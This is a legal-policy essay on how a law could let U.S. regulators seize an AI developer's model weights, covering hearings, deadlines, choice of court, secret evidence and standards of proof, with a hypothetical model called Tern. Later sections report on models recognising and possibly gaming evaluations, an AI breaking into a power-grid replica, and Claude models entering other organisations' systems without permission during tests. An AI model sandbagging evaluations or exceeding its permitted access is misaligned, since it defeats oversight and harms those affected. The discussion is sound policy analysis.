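The government would probably rely most on *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case on how long an owner can be made to wait after a seizure. In February 2019, Alabama police found marijuana in a car that Halima Culley had lent to her son, and they seized the car. The state filed for forfeiture ten days later. Culley did not get the car back for 20 months, partly because she was slow to respond. She argued that the Constitution entitled her to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the car while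 the case was pending. The Court held, six to three, that an owner has a right to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate, earlier hearing. To decide whether a forfeiture hearing is timely, judges consider the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner's case.

This would be hard to apply to Tern. The majority thought the forfeiture hearing protected the owner well enough. But a regulator who wanted to hold Tern for a year, test it and give it back might never file for forfeiture, in which case Northmere would get no later hearing. The majority also drew on a long history, starting with a 1789 customs law that let collectors hold ships and goods until trial. There is much less history behind taking a company's main product in case it proves dangerous.

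The majority in *Culley* is also less solid than the vote suggests, because five of the nine justices had doubts about forfeiture, the practice that the government would cite as precedent. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the ruling "sweeps far more broadly than the narrow question presented", as quoted in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Culley v. Marshall*. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether modern forfeiture is constitutional. They think the *Mathews* test is meant for disputes over government benefits, and that due process originally required a jury trial before the government took property, apart from old exceptions for piracy, customs and taxes.

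In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether a hearing can wait until after the government acts. Congress would therefore be safer requiring an early hearing in a seizure law than providing only the minimum process that courts might accept.

### Three designs

**A hearing before the seizure.** The nearest existing model is in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides for the takeover of failing financial companies:

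1. The Treasury Secretary decides that a company has defaulted or is about to. This normally follows a recommendation backed by two-thirds of the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).
2. The Secretary tells the company. If its directors agree, the FDIC takes over as receiver, which means that it runs the company and winds it up.
3. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition in the federal district court in Washington.
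4. The company can oppose the petition at a confidential hearing. The judge asks only whether the Secretary's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that the government usually finds easy to meet.
5. If the court has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the Secretary wins automatically.

Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition can go to prison for up to five years, which helps prevent a panic among creditors. The bank's managers know about the case but cannot send the bank abroad, whereas Northmere's engineers could send Tern abroad. A hearing before the seizure would therefore be suitable in an AI developer's case only if officials had already frozen the weights or trusted the company not to move them.

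A court can approve a seizure by secret order and hold a hearing afterwards, as with search warrants and trade secret seizures. Federal officers also usually need a warrant to seize property for forfeiture, under the U.S. Code (2010). The judge checks the evidence before the seizure but hears only from the government, so a good law would require the agency to include the facts that favour the owner. In Northmere's case, those include the company's objections to the leaked test.

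Some U.S. laws let the government act before it has a court order but set a deadline for applying for one. The U.S. Code's section on foreign-intelligence searches, *Issuance of order*, lets the Attorney General start an emergency search without an order. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The Code has the same rule for emergency wiretaps.

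Banking law has a harsher version, in which the owner must sue. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, can appoint a receiver without notice or a hearing. Under *12 USC 191*, the bank then has 30 days to challenge the appointment in court, and if it does nothing, the takeover stands. Under a similar rule, an AI developer with good lawyers would certainly sue, but it would have to challenge a decision already in force without having seen much of the evidence.

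Officials would seldom have too little time to reach a judge before a seizure, because federal judges can approve search warrants by telephone. Judges took days over most trade secret seizures, but those were commercial disputes, and a court could keep a judge on call for emergencies. There might be no time if officials saw someone in the act of copying Tern, but a freeze would be enough to stop the copying. The best arrangement is probably to require a secret court order before a seizure and a hearing soon after the order. When minutes matter, officials could freeze the material before getting the order, but not remove it.

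### The clocks in existing law

The table compares deadlines that a new law could copy. A temporary restraining order is a short-term court order that forbids someone to do something until the court can hold a proper hearing. Its rules are in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and the forfeiture deadlines are in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* of the U.S. Code.

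| Power | Clock starts | Time allowed | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest without a warrant | Arrest | 48 hours for a judge to check the grounds | Detention becomes unlawful, barring extraordinary circumstances |
| Emergency foreign-intelligence search or wiretap | Attorney General's authorisation | 7 days to apply | It must stop, and courts cannot receive the results as evidence |
| Restraining order without notice | Entry of the order | Up to 14 days, with one extension of the same length | The order expires |
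| Civil forfeiture: notice to the owner | Seizure | 60 days | The government returns the property but can try again |
| Civil forfeiture: complaint in court | Owner's claim | 90 days | The government releases the property and loses the right to civil forfeiture for that offence |
| Takeover of a failing financial company | Court receives the petition | 24 hours for the court to rule | The government wins |

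The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. Under the intelligence law, the seven days begin when the Attorney General authorises the search, even if officers enter the building later. The same seven days limit both the search and the application, so an official who applies on the last afternoon leaves the judge almost no time. For Tern, the period should start with the first lock, because if it started only when custody was complete, officials could postpone the deadline by taking longer to secure the copy in Ireland.

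The forfeiture deadlines would be far too slow for an AI model. They apply when an agency starts a forfeiture without going to court, which it can generally do only with property worth up to $500,000. If Congress copied them for Tern, the agency would have 60 days to send notice, Northmere would have at least 35 days to file its claim, and the agency would have another 90 days to sue. If both sides used all that time, the case would take 185 days to reach a judge, and Northmere would have lost about $250 million in revenue. Extensions could make the wait longer.

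Forfeiture law lets an owner ask for early release of seized property because of hardship, for example if the seizure prevents a business from functioning. If the agency has not agreed within 15 days, the owner can ask a court, which must normally decide within 30 days. But the owner has to show that the hardship outweighs the risk that the property will disappear, which would be difficult with a file that is easy to copy.

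Deadlines also change after a law passes. Under the emergency power to search premises for foreign intelligence, the Attorney General originally had 24 hours to apply to a judge (U.S. Code, 1994). Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. It has been less willing to shorten the time owners wait. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DUE PROCESS Act of 2016* would have cut the forfeiture notice period to 30 days and added an initial hearing, but the period is still 60 days.

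### What happens if nobody decides

If a judge misses the deadline because of illness or the need for another day, the default rule decides whether the government or the owner prevails. Under the Dodd-Frank rule, the government gets the company even though no judge has approved the takeover. The intelligence law instead requires the government to stop, even though no judge has found anything wrong with the search.

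Each default also gives one side a reason to delay. If a seizure is approved by default when the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, a regulator could file thousands of pages about Tern and benefit if the judge could not finish reading them. If the default is release, Northmere could benefit by raising technical objections until the time ran out.

Wrongly releasing weights is harder to correct than wrongly holding them. A court can end custody at any time and order compensation, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied after their release. That is a good reason not to return Tern immediately just because a judge was late, but a weaker reason to let the agency keep full control, because the court could order a freeze instead.

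A sensible law would consider whether the agency or the court missed the deadline. If the agency failed to file on time, the seizure should end, as in forfeiture cases. If the agency filed on time and the court was late, the weights could stay locked for a few more days, but the agency would lose access to them. After that, a higher court could take over the case.

Congress could also undermine a default release by accident. The government does not have to return contraband (property that is illegal to possess) when it misses the deadline for sending notice of a forfeiture. If the Sanders-Casar ban became law and Tern had one of the forbidden traits, a seizure law with the same exception would let officials keep its weights no matter how late they acted.

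The intelligence law's ban on using the results also needs some adjustment. Suppose examiners found that Tern could break into a power grid, and a judge then refused to confirm the seizure. A strict ban would stop the examiners from warning anyone. The existing law allows officials to use information about Americans, with the Attorney General's approval, if it indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Under a similar exception, officials could alert grid operators but would gain no right to keep the model.

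### Northmere under a 48-hour rule and a 7-day rule

Suppose officials lock Tern at 5 p.m. on a Friday. One possible law gives a judge 48 hours to confirm the seizure after hearing both sides, and another gives the judge seven days and lets examiners test the model in the meantime. The copying time in the table is based on the file size, while the times for testing and legal work are rough assumptions.

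| Time since the lock | 48-hour rule | 7-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Friday, 5 p.m.) | Tern goes offline at all three sites | The same |
| 1 hour | Officers have a checked copy of the weights | The same |
| 12 hours (Saturday, 5 a.m.) | The agency files its evidence | The agency starts interviewing engineers |
| 24 hours (Saturday, 5 p.m.) | Northmere files its reply and the log of the leaked test | Northmere receives a summary of the evidence |
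| 44 hours (Sunday, 1 p.m.) | The judge hears both sides | Examiners build a replica control network |
| 48 hours (Sunday, 5 p.m.) | The judge has confirmed custody, or Tern goes back online | Building continues |
| 96 hours (Tuesday, 5 p.m.) | If custody continues, testing is under way | Examiners have repeated the 20 attempts on the finished model |
| 120 hours (Wednesday, 5 p.m.) | Testing continues | The agency files the results |
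| 144 hours (Thursday, 5 p.m.) | Testing continues | The judge has heard both sides' experts |
| 168 hours (Friday, 5 p.m.) | Testing continues | The judge has confirmed custody, or Tern goes back online |

If Northmere won, the outage would have cost it about $2.7 million under the 48-hour rule and $9.6 million under the 7-day rule. After two days, the judge would have only the leaked page, Northmere's log and whatever the lawyers could find over a weekend. After seven, the judge could also have a fresh test of the finished model, which would answer Northmere's main objection.

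The extra five days can cause harm beyond lost revenue, because if the agency can test Tern before a judge has heard Northmere, it may learn most of what it wanted even if it then loses. The trade secret procedure avoids this by keeping both sides away from the seized material until the hearing. But without testing, a 7-day rule would give the judge little more information than the 48-hour rule does.

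Congress could require a quick review on paper followed by a full hearing. Within 48 hours of the seizure, a judge would read the papers and decide whether the agency had reasonable grounds, much as judges do for people arrested without a warrant. The full hearing would follow within seven days. Any testing before then would have to follow a plan the judge had approved. The majority in *Culley* did not think the Constitution gives owners of seized property more protection at this early stage than it gives arrested people, but left legislatures free to provide more.

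The law should also specify that weekends count toward the deadline, as the Supreme Court has held they do for arrests. Otherwise, officials could lock a model on a Friday evening and not have to go before a judge until Tuesday evening.

### Which court

Tern's American copies are in Ohio and Oregon, so they come under different federal district courts. A judge can usually issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. Two judges might disagree about the evidence, or sign their orders hours apart, which would give someone at the second site time to act. It would be better for one court with nationwide authority to approve both seizures.

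Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would take its case to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that normally works from a written record. The dispute over Tern, however, depends on what engineers did in a test, which a trial judge can establish by questioning them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has nationwide jurisdiction and is used to handling secrets. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal district courts. At least three must live within 20 miles of the District of Columbia, so the government can usually reach one quickly. If a judge refuses an application, the government cannot take the same one to another judge, but it can appeal to a special three-judge court. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, lets the Treasury Secretary amend a rejected petition and refile it immediately.

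The court's main drawback is that it usually hears only the government. The ordinary district court in Washington has more experience with contested cases involving secret evidence, because it handled the Guantánamo detainees' challenges to their imprisonment, so it is probably the best choice for the confirmation hearing. For the initial secret order, Congress could still copy the rule that bars the government from taking an application to a second judge after the first has refused it.

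### Secret evidence

The regulator's case against Tern relies on a leaked page, but other cases could depend on intelligence, such as an intercepted message showing that foreign spies had a source inside the company. The government would want to show that message to the judge alone. Northmere could then lose its main product without knowing what it had to disprove.

In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it before losing its property, but no right to see the classified evidence. This protection is almost useless to a company when the important evidence is classified.

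A summary can partly make up for evidence that is kept secret. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado discusses a House bill that would require the government to publish a list of organisations that extract the abilities of American models by deception. She warns that designations based on opaque evidence would raise due process concerns and might harm the wrong organisations. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each designation, with classified sources protected. A seized company needs more detail than the public does, because it has to answer the allegation. "Officials have evidence of a dangerous capability" would be useless to Northmere, which would need to know which version of Tern the evidence concerned, what the model did and roughly when.

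Lawyers with security clearances could go further. In the Guantánamo cases, detainees' lawyers could read much of the classified evidence but could not discuss it with their clients. Britain uses "special advocates" in a similar way. Such a lawyer could challenge the reliability of an intercepted message but might not realise that it described a routine backup. A Northmere engineer would see that at once. The court could reduce this problem by letting one or two of the company's engineers get clearances in advance. A large developer that already works for the military would probably have some engineers with clearances.

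### Technical advisers

Few judges could tell from a page of results whether a test of Tern was sound. The foreign intelligence court can get help from outside advisers. Its presiding judge and the review court's presiding judge must name at least five, all of whom must qualify for access to classified information. They may be experts in privacy, intelligence or communications technology. The court must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and can also appoint one for technical help.

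The court also has lawyers who look for flaws in the government's case. When the government applies to wiretap an American, these lawyers give the judge a written analysis of whether the evidence is sufficient, what its weaknesses are and whether to approve the application. A lawyer in that role would be valuable before a judge issued a secret order against Northmere, because nobody else would be there to ask which checkpoint the engineer had tested.

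Ordinary federal judges can appoint experts too, but finding one usually takes weeks. A 48-hour rule leaves no time for that, so the court would need a standing list of experts who already had clearances. Conflicts of interest would be a serious difficulty, because many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one. Academics and staff of independent testing organisations would be safer choices, as long as neither the agency nor Northmere's competitors paid them.

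### Appeals

Whoever loses the confirmation hearing will probably appeal, so the law has to determine who holds Tern in the meantime. Under Dodd-Frank, no court can suspend a takeover during an appeal. The company has 30 days to appeal and the appeals court must act quickly, but the receiver may have sold much of the business before the court rules. Under the intelligence law, however, judges can suspend orders while a higher court considers them.

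If Northmere lost and its appeal automatically suspended the seizure, it would get the weights back and could copy them before the appeals court ruled. The agency should therefore keep custody during the appeal unless a judge decides otherwise. But until the appeal is over, the agency should not be able to delete the weights, share them with another agency or start new tests, because doing so could make the appeal pointless.

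If the government lost, releasing the weights immediately could make its own appeal pointless in the same way. An automatic pause of perhaps three days would give the appeals court time to decide whether to keep the weights locked longer. Without a firm limit, though, the agency could lose at every hearing and still hold Tern until customers had moved on. At $1.4 million a day, a three-day pause would cost Northmere about $4 million, while keeping the weights locked through a six-month appeal would cost it about $250 million.

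## What must be proved, and how strongly

A judge who hears the dispute over Tern needs to know what the agency has to prove. If the agency only has to prove that Northmere broke a reporting rule, it could win every hearing without showing that the model is dangerous. But it could lose even with excellent evidence if it has to prove that Tern will cause a disaster.

### Violation, capability or future harm

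A seizure law could require proof of a past violation, of a dangerous capability or of likely future harm. A violation is usually the easiest to prove because it leaves records. The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act similarly deals with incidents that have already occurred. It would require companies to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them, so the companies would supply much of the evidence.

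A rule violation is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A company might file a late report about a harmless model, or build a dangerous one while following every rule. A fine is normally a better response to a late report than seizing the weights.

A capability is something the model can do if a user, or the model itself, tries to do it. Examiners can test for it, and one clear success is strong evidence. If Tern broke into a realistic replica of a control network while Northmere's expert watched, the company could hardly deny that Tern had the ability. But a law that required proof only of capability might cover every leading model, which is also a common objection to the Sanders-Casar ban.

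Future harm is the hardest to prove because it depends on a chain of uncertain events. Suppose a judge is 80 per cent sure that Tern can break into a power grid. Suppose also that, if it can, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone gets it to try within a year, and a 30 per cent chance that the attempt causes serious damage. The chance of serious damage within the year is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 5 per cent. The judge could not find that serious damage was more likely than not, despite being fairly sure that Tern can break into a grid.

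The wording of the law can make the government's case easier or harder to prove. Anthropic recently pitched a draft bill to members of Congress under which the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The word "risk" helps the government, because a judge can be highly confident that a risk exists even if the chance of disaster is only 5 per cent. But the company could argue that an attack at some point in the next year is not "imminent".

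### Where American law requires clear and convincing evidence

American courts mostly use clear and convincing evidence where a mistake would deprive someone of more than money. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill and did not dispute the state's account of what he had done, but he disputed two psychiatrists' prediction, based on that account, that he was dangerous. Northmere might likewise accept that the leaked page is genuine but deny that it shows a danger.

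The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in Addington v. Texas (1979). Chief Justice Burger explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. Under the preponderance standard they bear it about equally, which suits a dispute over money. But someone who could be locked up indefinitely should not have to "share equally with society the risk of error".

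The Court also refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In a criminal trial, the question is whether the accused did a particular thing, while a commitment hearing depends on what experts think the facts mean. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove future danger to the criminal standard, because psychiatry was so uncertain. It also expected doctors and relatives to notice mistaken commitments and have them corrected. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law journal article, argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard and left the problem of unreliable psychiatrists to experts and legislatures.

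In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could permanently end parents' rights over their children, partly because the state could spend far more on its case than the parents could. That argument would help Northmere less, since a large developer can afford good lawyers and knows much more about its model than the government does.

*Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984) is closer to Northmere's situation because nobody's liberty or family was at stake. Colorado wanted to divert water from a river that farms and companies in New Mexico already used. The Court required Colorado to show its factual claims were "highly probable", reasoning that cutting off an existing use does certain and immediate harm, while the benefits of a new use may be speculative and remote. Colorado lost, largely because it had offered general assertions instead of specific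 plans. Northmere could argue that an outage would certainly hurt its customers, while an attack on the grid is speculative. The government would answer that a dispute over water for farms is a poor comparison with the risk of an attack that could kill people.

None of these cases requires the higher standard for seizing a company's property. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), a securities fraud case, the Court explained that the preponderance standard is enough even for severe civil penalties, unless they affect particularly important individual interests such as liberty. Civil forfeiture also uses the preponderance standard. Congress could therefore probably choose it for Tern, but there is some precedent for a higher standard. *Addington* notes that some states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud and similar wrongdoing, partly to protect the defendant's reputation.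 Accusing Northmere of hiding a dangerous capability would be much like accusing it of fraud.

Federal bail law applies the higher standard to predictions. A judge can hold a defendant before trial as a danger to others only if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). A seizure law could similarly ask whether any order short of custody would keep the public safe. That question is easier to answer than whether Tern will cause a disaster, because the judge can examine which risks would remain after a freeze or a shutdown.

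### Probable cause, preponderance and deference

Probable cause is much easier to establish. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court required only a "fair probability". The police had an anonymous letter accusing a couple of drug dealing and had confirmed some of its predictions about their travel. The page about Tern is better evidence in one respect, because the regulator knows who supplied it. Officials could strengthen it by confirming that the test took place.

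Under the preponderance standard, the judge would also weigh Northmere's objections to the test. The agency would lose if the two accounts seemed equally likely.

A judge who reviews an agency's decision deferentially usually asks whether officials considered the relevant evidence and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person could reach, not whether the agency was right. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Tern can attack a grid. The agency would lose under the preponderance standard, but it could win under deferential review if a reasonable official might have read the evidence differently.

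The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how closely the D.C. Circuit should examine a shutdown order, so the court would probably apply the deferential test to the facts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. A company could therefore get a fresh ruling on whether an event counts as a covered incident, but not on whether the event happened. Deference could also undermine a high standard of proof. If Congress required clear and convincing evidence but let the agency decide whether its evidence met that standard, a court might ask only whether the agency's decision was reasonable. The statute should state that the judge decides whether the evidence meets the standard.

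### Calculating a threshold

Decision theory offers one way to choose a standard. Let *p* be the probability that a model is really dangerous, *C* the cost of seizing a harmless model, and *H* the harm that follows if officials leave a dangerous one alone. Seizing the model is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of seizing is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *H*. Seizing is the better choice when

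*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a wrongful seizure costs $10 billion and a missed danger costs $100 billion, the threshold for seizure is a probability of danger of 10/110, or about 9 per cent. At that probability, ten of every eleven seized models would be harmless. The ten mistakes would cost $100 billion in total, as much as the disaster the eleventh seizure prevented.

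The same formula can convert a standard of proof into a judgement about how bad a wrongful seizure is compared with a missed danger. A court that wants to be 75 per cent sure before it approves a seizure is treating a wrongful seizure as three times as bad. The table gives this ratio for all four standards, using the average answers that federal judges gave in a survey by the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff, published in 1982.

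| Standard | Judges' average estimate | Implied cost of a wrongful seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | About 45% | 0.8 times the harm from a missed danger |
| Preponderance of the evidence | About 55% | 1.2 times |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | 3 times |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | About 90% | 9 times |

Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported that estimates from judges in the federal court in Brooklyn ranged from 60 to 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76 to 95 per cent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts don't normally give jurors percentages. The Supreme Court admitted in *Addington* that the choice of standard might not always make much difference to the result, but it thought the choice still showed how much society values liberty.

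### What the formula leaves out

*H* should include only the harm that a seizure would prevent. If there is an even chance that someone has hidden a copy of the weights abroad and would use it despite the seizure, the $100 billion falls to $50 billion and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

The formula also compares seizure with doing nothing, although officials could order a freeze instead. Suppose a freeze would prevent $95 billion of the damage, leaving only $5 billion for custody to prevent. If moving from a freeze to custody would cost another $5 billion when the model was harmless, the threshold for custody would be 50 per cent.

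Nobody knows the true costs, and the official who estimates them may want the seizure. Raising *H* from $100 billion to $200 billion lowers the threshold from 9 to about 5 per cent without any new evidence about the model. Officials may also have motives other than safety. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and a low threshold would make it easier to disguise such punishment as a safety measure.

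### How high the bar should be

Supporters of a high standard of proof can point to the risk of abuse and to the effect of a low standard on honest companies. If a company could lose its main product because of a bad result in an early test, its engineers would have a reason to run fewer tests and write less down. A low standard could therefore deprive regulators of some of the evidence they need.

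The case against a high bar is strongest for rare but very large harms. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $20 billion, twice the cost of a $10 billion wrongful seizure, but the evidence would fall far short of the preponderance standard. The formula puts the threshold at 1 per cent. But almost no developer could prove that the risk from a leading model was below 1 per cent, so a law with that threshold would let officials seize nearly any leading model.

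Critics thought Anthropic's draft bill set the bar too high. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought the draft seemed to create an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch, according to a summary of his complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of the bill.

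The $1 billion figure is not obviously too high. If blocking a harmless model cost $10 billion and a dangerous one would do only $1 billion of damage, the formula would require officials to be 91 per cent sure that the model was dangerous. The critics have a better case against the word "imminent". Someone with the weights could use a dangerous capability at any time, and an attacker might already have a copy before officials could prove that an attack was close.

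Congress could avoid much of this dispute by listing a few capabilities that it considers dangerous enough to justify custody, such as the ability to break into a power grid without human help. The agency would then have to prove that the model had one of them and that a milder order would not be enough. The court would not have to predict how much harm the model might cause, so officials could no longer win by imagining a bigger disaster.

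### A low bar for a short hold

A law could also set a low standard for a short hold and a higher one for continued custody. Several states do something like this with guns. Under a 2018 Florida law, a judge can order a person to give up firearms, without hearing from that person first, if there is reasonable cause to believe the person poses a significant danger. To keep the guns for up to a year, the police must prove the danger at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence.

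For Tern, the arithmetic supports this less straightforwardly, because a longer hold costs more but also prevents more harm. Suppose an attack on the grid would do $10 billion of damage and that, if Tern has the ability, there is a 1 per cent chance each week that someone uses it. For a one-week hold, *H* is $100 million and *C* is about $10 million in lost revenue, so the threshold is 9 per cent. Over a year, the chance of an attack rises to about 41 per cent and *H* to $4.1 billion. If lost revenue were still the only cost, *C* would be $500 million and the threshold would be only 11 per cent.

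The threshold rises much further if customers leave for good. If a year in custody destroyed a business worth $5 billion, the threshold would be 55 per cent. If grid operators could also repair their systems within six months, custody after that would prevent nothing, and *H* would fall to $2.3 billion. The threshold would then reach 68 per cent, which is within the range that the Brooklyn judges gave for clear and convincing evidence.

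A judge should also demand more after a week because the evidence can be expected to be better by then than on the first evening. But the compromise works only if the short hold really ends, so an agency that fails to meet the higher standard should not be able to start another short hold on the same evidence.

### What tests can prove in 2026

Capability tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than at proving that it lacks one. If the leaked test was sound, 7 successes in 20 attempts would be strong evidence that the tested version of Tern could break into the replica. If examiners repeated the test on the finished model and it failed all 20 times, they could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate above about 14 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success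 rate above 1 per cent, the examiners would need about 300 failures in a row.

These figures assume that Tern tries its best, which it might not do if it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models have become far more capable since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

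Some tests have also become too easy. According to a blog post about the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score near the top. A top score can prove that a model has reached a certain level of ability, but not how far the model exceeds it.

Proof about a model's goals is weaker still. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to game the benchmark during training.

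METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give an idea of how such evidence would fare in court. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) was low in July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

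METR later had much better access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A judge might accept "plausible" as probable cause, but not as a preponderance of the evidence, and certainly not as clear and convincing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together, so giving examiners more access will not always settle a dispute.

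A law would also have to specify who runs the tests. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still have some conflict of interest, because they might want the developer to hire them again.

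### Records, whistleblowers and logs

A company's internal records are the best evidence of what its managers knew, especially records that predate any dispute. They are less reliable evidence of problems that nobody noticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the classifiers it uses to automatically block dangerous requests had contained a gap for eleven months. Its earlier records would have supported an honest but mistaken claim that the classifier was working.

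Whistleblowers can tell officials where to look, but many of their warnings are opinions about the future. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August and is joining METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that companies are on track to impose unprecedented risk on society, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. His experience is a reason to take the warning seriously, but a judge could not use the warning to find that a particular model had a particular ability. The engineer's page about Tern would be more useful in court, though it is much less dramatic.

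Logs can be strong proof of past events if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

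Logs like these could prove clearly that Claude entered the systems but leave its reasons in dispute. One of Calvin's complaints was about a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, which Anthropic later walked back. The same difficulty would arise under the AI Kill Switch Act, because its definition of loss of control depends on whether a system pursued a goal that nobody intended. A law based only on what the system did would be easier to apply.

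For Tern, the evidence that would probably meet each standard looks like this:

| Standard | Evidence about Tern |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The leaked page, once officials confirm that the test took place |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The full log, if it shows a sound test and a checkpoint close to the finished model |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Repeated break-ins by the finished model while Northmere's expert watches |

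To get the evidence in the last row, the agency would have to test the finished model without its filters, and it may be unable to do that before it has a copy. This is a strong argument for a lower standard of proof at the start.

### Who has to prove it

The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so in disputes about AI models the burden may matter as much as the standard. The government normally bears the burden when it takes property, but Congress has sometimes shifted it. Until 2000, the government could win most civil forfeiture cases by showing probable cause, unless the owner then proved that the property was not subject to forfeiture. After years of complaints about abuse, Congress changed the law to require the government to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

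The approval schemes that Mark and Scher discuss would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before marketing a model. That is easier to justify for a new model, because a developer that fails can do more tests and apply again. A similar rule for seizures would be much harsher. If Anthropic's 186-page report was not enough to rule out misalignment confidently, officials could take almost any leading model just by pointing out that its developer had not proved it safe.

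The agency should therefore have to persuade the judge that the model is dangerous. But the developer has most of the evidence, so the law could require the developer to produce it. If Northmere wants to argue that the leaked test used a faulty set-up, it should have to hand over the log.

### When a developer refuses to cooperate

American courts can hold a refusal to produce evidence against a company. In *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), the Supreme Court let a state court presume that a company that withheld documents and witnesses had no good defence. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can treat a disputed fact as proved if a party disobeys an order to provide evidence about it. The judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep them from the other side. A judge could presume this about Northmere's early checkpoint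 if the company had deleted it to obstruct the regulator, but not if it had deleted it in a routine clean-up.

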